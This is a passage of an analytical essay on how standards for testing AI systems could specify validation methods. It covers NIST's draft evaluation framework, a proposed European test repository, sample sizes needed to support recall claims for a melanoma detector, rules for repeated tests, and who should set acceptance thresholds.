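NIST's *Outline* (2025), which describes a planned standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation, uses evaluation as the general term for determining how far a system meets documented criteria. Testing is one method of evaluation and follows a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. Verification checks the system against its specification. Validation, in the engineering sense, checks whether the system meets the user's needs in the context where it will be used, so the evaluator has to know both the user and the context. A melanoma detector could pass verification because it reaches the recall in its specification, but fail validation because the specification assumed better cameras than the clinic has.

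In its planned standard, NIST wants evaluators to report what they could and couldn't measure, why they made their choices, how uncertain the results are, and how far the results generalise. It also wants assessors to be independent and have enough resources. The standard will not prescribe technical methods, because NIST thinks the field is developing too fast. At the end of July 2026, NIST still listed the standard as a draft outline. It plans to submit the eventual text to a standards organisation, whose members can change it.

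In August, NIST published a separate draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which presents a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this method with one-size-fits-all tests. A commentary in Corporate Compliance Insights welcomes the approach because organisations can become very good at proving they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk.

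That danger is real, but a provider that customises its own assessment can also leave out the awkward objectives.

Tamponi and colleagues propose a compromise. General standards would define terms, principles and the minimum evidence a provider must supply. Standards for each domain would list the changes a system may face there, with their causes and possible remedies. The European standards bodies would also maintain a repository linking these risks to recommended tests, metrics and benchmarks. Providers could add methods and experiences, but these would only be informative.

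This proposal would bring a provider closest to knowing which test to run, but it is a plan for writing standards and has no finished list of changes or limits for any domain. It also calls for an exhaustive list in each domain but says that nobody can identify every risk, so the domain standards would need a rule for risks that are found later.

### Ten things to specify

These sources and the failures in the earlier cases suggest the following contents for a validation method.

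| Item | What the method specifies | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and conditions | Task, users, affected people, equipment and surroundings | A provider tests a detector on hospital patients and sells it for screening the public. |
| Test data | Where the data come from, who holds them and how they differ from the training data | A network scores well because it recognises a hospital's staining. |
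| Metrics | Definitions, main metric and reasons | A program that always outputs "no melanoma" scores 99.8%. |
| Sample size | Number of independent real positives and negatives, overall and per group | A provider presents one detected melanoma as a recall of 100% for dark skin. |
| Perturbations | Types, severities and combinations | A provider tests only the changes its system handles well. |
| Point of measurement | Component, whole system, or both | A detector passes its test, but the car still hits a pedestrian. |
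| Acceptance rule | Limit, treatment of uncertainty and number of attempts | A provider chooses the limit after seeing the results. |
| Repeatability between laboratories | Permitted differences, and a trial to measure them | A provider shops around for the laboratory that passes its system. |
| Re-test triggers | Changes to the system, its use or known attacks | A provider quotes last year's result for this year's model. |
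| Reporting | Data, versions, settings, failures and uncertainty | A buyer compares two figures that come from different tests. |

The entry on metrics has to specify which class counts as positive. For a children's video filter, Tamponi and colleagues treat harmless videos as the positives and prefer high precision, so that few of the videos shown are unsuitable. The earlier example had the same aim but treated unsuitable videos as the positives and preferred high recall. In that example, switching from the sensitive setting to the cautious one lowers precision for harmless videos only from 99.99% to 99.5%, but it lowers recall for unsuitable videos from 99% to 50%.

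Test data are more convincing if the provider has never had access to them. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST now grades models on exclusive data in selected areas. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* also mentions a NIST testbed, launched in July, that uses data kept from the developers. Withholding the data makes it hard to train a model on the test. But testing on withheld data is validation in the engineering sense only if the data match the product's intended use and the assessor runs the complete product.

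### How many cases a recall figure needs

Suppose a provider wants to show with 95% confidence that a melanoma detector has a recall of at least 95%. If its true recall were only 95%, the chance of finding all of n independent melanomas would be 0.95ⁿ. The test has to be large enough to make such luck unlikely:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

The provider therefore needs to test the system on 59 melanomas without missing any. To show a recall of at least 99%, it needs 299, again without missing any. DERM detected all 58 melanomas in Birmingham, one fewer than the lower target requires.

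This calculation puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, because recall higher than claimed is not a problem. The confidence intervals used earlier for DERM allow 2.5% on each side, and their lower end reaches 95% only after 73 melanomas without a miss. Both conventions are reasonable, so the method has to specify which one applies.

At a prevalence of 0.2%, the provider would have to test an average of about 29,500 randomly chosen people to find 59 melanomas, and about 149,500 to find 299. A random group of 29,500 has nearly an even chance of containing fewer than 59 melanomas, so the provider would need about 36,000 people to be 95% sure of finding at least 59.

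A test that allows no misses also fails many good detectors. One with a true recall of 98% would find all 59 melanomas only 30% of the time. Allowing c misses requires a larger sample, which has to satisfy

Σ C(n, i) × 0.05ⁱ × 0.95ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05, summed from i = 0 to c

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. The smallest samples that meet this condition are:

| Misses allowed | Melanomas needed | People needed on average at 0.2% prevalence | Chance that a detector with 98% recall passes |
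|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 29,500 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 46,500 | 44% |
| 5 | 208 | 104,000 | 76% |
| 9 | 311 | 155,500 | 90% |

Every row gives patients the same protection, because a detector with a recall of 95% or less passes at most 5% of the time. Larger samples make a good detector less likely to fail by chance. A standard could therefore set the confidence level and let the provider decide how large a test to pay for, as long as the provider chooses the row before testing.

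Few providers could examine 100,000 people. It is cheaper to measure recall on confirmed melanomas collected from clinics, and specificity on a separate random sample of the public. But melanomas from clinics are the ones that a patient or doctor noticed, so they may be easier to detect. The method would have to specify the share of small, early and unpigmented melanomas in the clinic sample.

Even with a random sample, somebody has to find out who really has melanoma. If doctors do biopsies only on the people the detector flags, nobody discovers the melanomas it misses, and its recall appears to be 100%. The provider would have to follow up the people the detector cleared, perhaps for a year or more.

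The cases must also be independent. Ten photographs of one melanoma count as one case, as do 60 video frames from one approach to a stop sign. To make the same claim for each of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, the provider needs at least 59 melanomas per type, or 354 in total. Collecting enough for the darkest types may take several years and many hospitals. Until then, the provider can report what it knows and limit the product's intended purpose, or a health service can require a professional to review the results, as NICE does for DERM.

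### Repeated tests and different laboratories

These calculations assume that the provider takes the test once. A detector with a true recall of exactly 95% passes the 59-case test about 5% of the time. If the provider runs ten such tests on fresh data, the chance of at least one pass is about 39%. An acceptance rule therefore has to limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter after each failure. The provider also has to register the test in advance so that it can't hide failures. AESIA's six steps would be much safer if the provider had to complete them before a single registered test.

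Chance can also make two competent laboratories disagree. If each tests the 98%-recall detector on its own set of 59 melanomas, one will pass it and the other will fail it 42% of the time. With 311 melanomas each and nine permitted misses, they disagree about 18% of the time.

Other disagreements come from unclear instructions. Laboratories may match bounding boxes differently or run the software on different computers. AESIA recommends testing on hardware that replicates the final product's, and notes that changes in numerical precision can affect a system in production. Before publishing a method, a committee could ask several laboratories to apply it to the same few systems, first with the same data and then with their own. Large differences on the same data would mean the wording needs work, while differences that appear only with separate data would come from chance or the choice of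 data.

A provider that re-tests its detector after every monthly update and needs 208 new melanomas each time would need nearly 2,500 a year. If it reuses the old ones, it gradually tunes the detector to them. A reasonable compromise is to run the old and new versions on the same cases after a small change, and to require a full test after a large one. McNemar's test, one of the tests AESIA lists, suits small changes because it considers only the cases on which the two versions disagree. But several small losses can add up, so the provider should compare each version with the last one that passed a full test as well as with its immediate predecessor.

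### Who should set the threshold

In the Spanish example, the provider sets the threshold, whereas in NIST's framework, the organisation conducting the assessment starts from its own objectives. NIST's approach works well for a company that buys software to sort its own invoices, since the company bears most of the consequences of errors. It works less well for recruitment or medicine, where applicants and patients have no part in the assessment.

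A provider knows its product best but has an interest in a low threshold. A committee for one sector would know more about the harm than a general committee and could consult patients or applicants, though companies may dominate it. A regulator has the best claim to decide how much harm the public should accept, because it answers to elected institutions, but it may lack technical knowledge, and a threshold set in a legal text is slow to change.

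A regulator, a standards body and the provider can divide these tasks. For skin-cancer screening, the regulator could decide that software may miss no more than one melanoma in 20. A medical standard would turn this limit into a test, for example that the software must miss no more than five of 208 melanomas from at least five hospitals. The provider would choose the decision threshold and could promise better performance than the minimum. The European Commission could set limits like the one-in-20 miss rate through common specifications.

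Publishing every product's result alongside the minimum would give providers some reason to keep improving after they reach it. A harder problem is that many high-risk systems have no agreed right answer. A bank never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans, so it can't measure the share of good borrowers it turns away. For the Spanish promotion system, people may not even agree on what a correct promotion is, but a regulator could still set limits on things it can measure, such as how often a ranking changes when somebody rewords an employee's record without changing the facts.

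Numerical limits therefore make most sense where experts can establish the right answer and a mistake does serious harm. For other systems, the provider may have to set the limit itself, subject to review by an outside assessor.

### A changing repository and legal certainty

Tamponi and colleagues want a repository because technology changes faster than standards, and benchmarks can become obsolete within months. But a company preparing a product needs rules that stay the same long enough for it to meet them. Suppose a provider tests its system in March with a recommended set of image corruptions, the repository adds a harder set in June, and the product goes on sale in September. The provider needs to know whether the March test still counts.

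Under the proposal, a provider that follows the standard would presumably keep its presumption of conformity when newer methods appear, because contributions from providers are only informative and the recommended practices change through official updates. But this legal certainty depends on keeping the newest methods out of the binding rules. Following a web page that changes every month could hardly give a presumption of conformity, because the Commission would not have assessed each version. An authority could perhaps use a new entry as evidence that an old test was inadequate, which would leave the provider with less certainty than the standard alone suggests.

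Dated editions would solve much of the problem. The standard could specify the acceptance rule, the sample-size calculation and the form of the report, and refer to a dated edition of the repository for the corruptions and attacks. After registering its test, a provider could keep using the edition then in force for, say, another 12 months. The standards bodies would withdraw a method immediately only if someone showed that it gave seriously wrong results, as was shown for several tests of defended image classifiers. The proposal doesn't settle whether the Commission could legally cite such a standard.

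Someone also has to maintain the repository. Tamponi and colleagues mention a similar OECD catalogue and say that it isn't up to date. The Spanish guides are also out of date, although AESIA planned to update them regularly. Their December 2025 editions name Part 2 of the trustworthiness standard as the future basis for assessing accuracy and robustness, but those subjects now appear to be in Parts 4 and 5. A repository would need permanent staff and reviewers with no stake in the methods that providers submit, because providers have an incentive to propose tests that their own systems pass.

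### Separate standards for separate sectors

The case for vertical standards is strongest where a general rule would leave the important choice to the provider. A general standard can require a provider to test "relevant" perturbations, while one for tissue slides can name the stains and scanners and set the severities. Tamponi and colleagues point out that the Commission originally requested specifications for particular domains where relevant. Where a standard can't cover every purpose, the Commission wanted at least a range of technical options with guidance on using them. Tamponi and colleagues add that the checklist for assessing harmonised standards rules out arbitrary choices in their mandatory parts.

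Having separate standards for each sector has drawbacks, though. Suppose a company sells the same person detector for lorries, hospital wards and shops. Three standards might each require 208 cases, or 624 in total, and the company would have to buy and interpret three documents. If one standard counted a person as found at a box overlap of 0.5 and another at 0.7, the company couldn't compare its own results. Some products wouldn't fit clearly into one sector, and their providers would probably choose the most lenient standard. A dozen new projects would also compete with the unfinished general standards for many of the same experts.

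Tamponi and colleagues reply that domain standards don't cause fragmentation if they build on general ones. They are right about definitions, statistical rules and report formats, which a general standard can set once for everyone. The person detector would still have to be tested three times, but much of that testing is worthwhile, because a good result in a shop is weak evidence that the detector will find a patient lying on the floor of a dark ward.

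NIST avoids specific methods on the grounds that the field is changing too fast, but this reason is much weaker for melanoma and tuberculosis detectors than for assistants built on language models. The detectors use supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and NIST itself describes supervised learning as relatively mature, with well-established evaluation methods.
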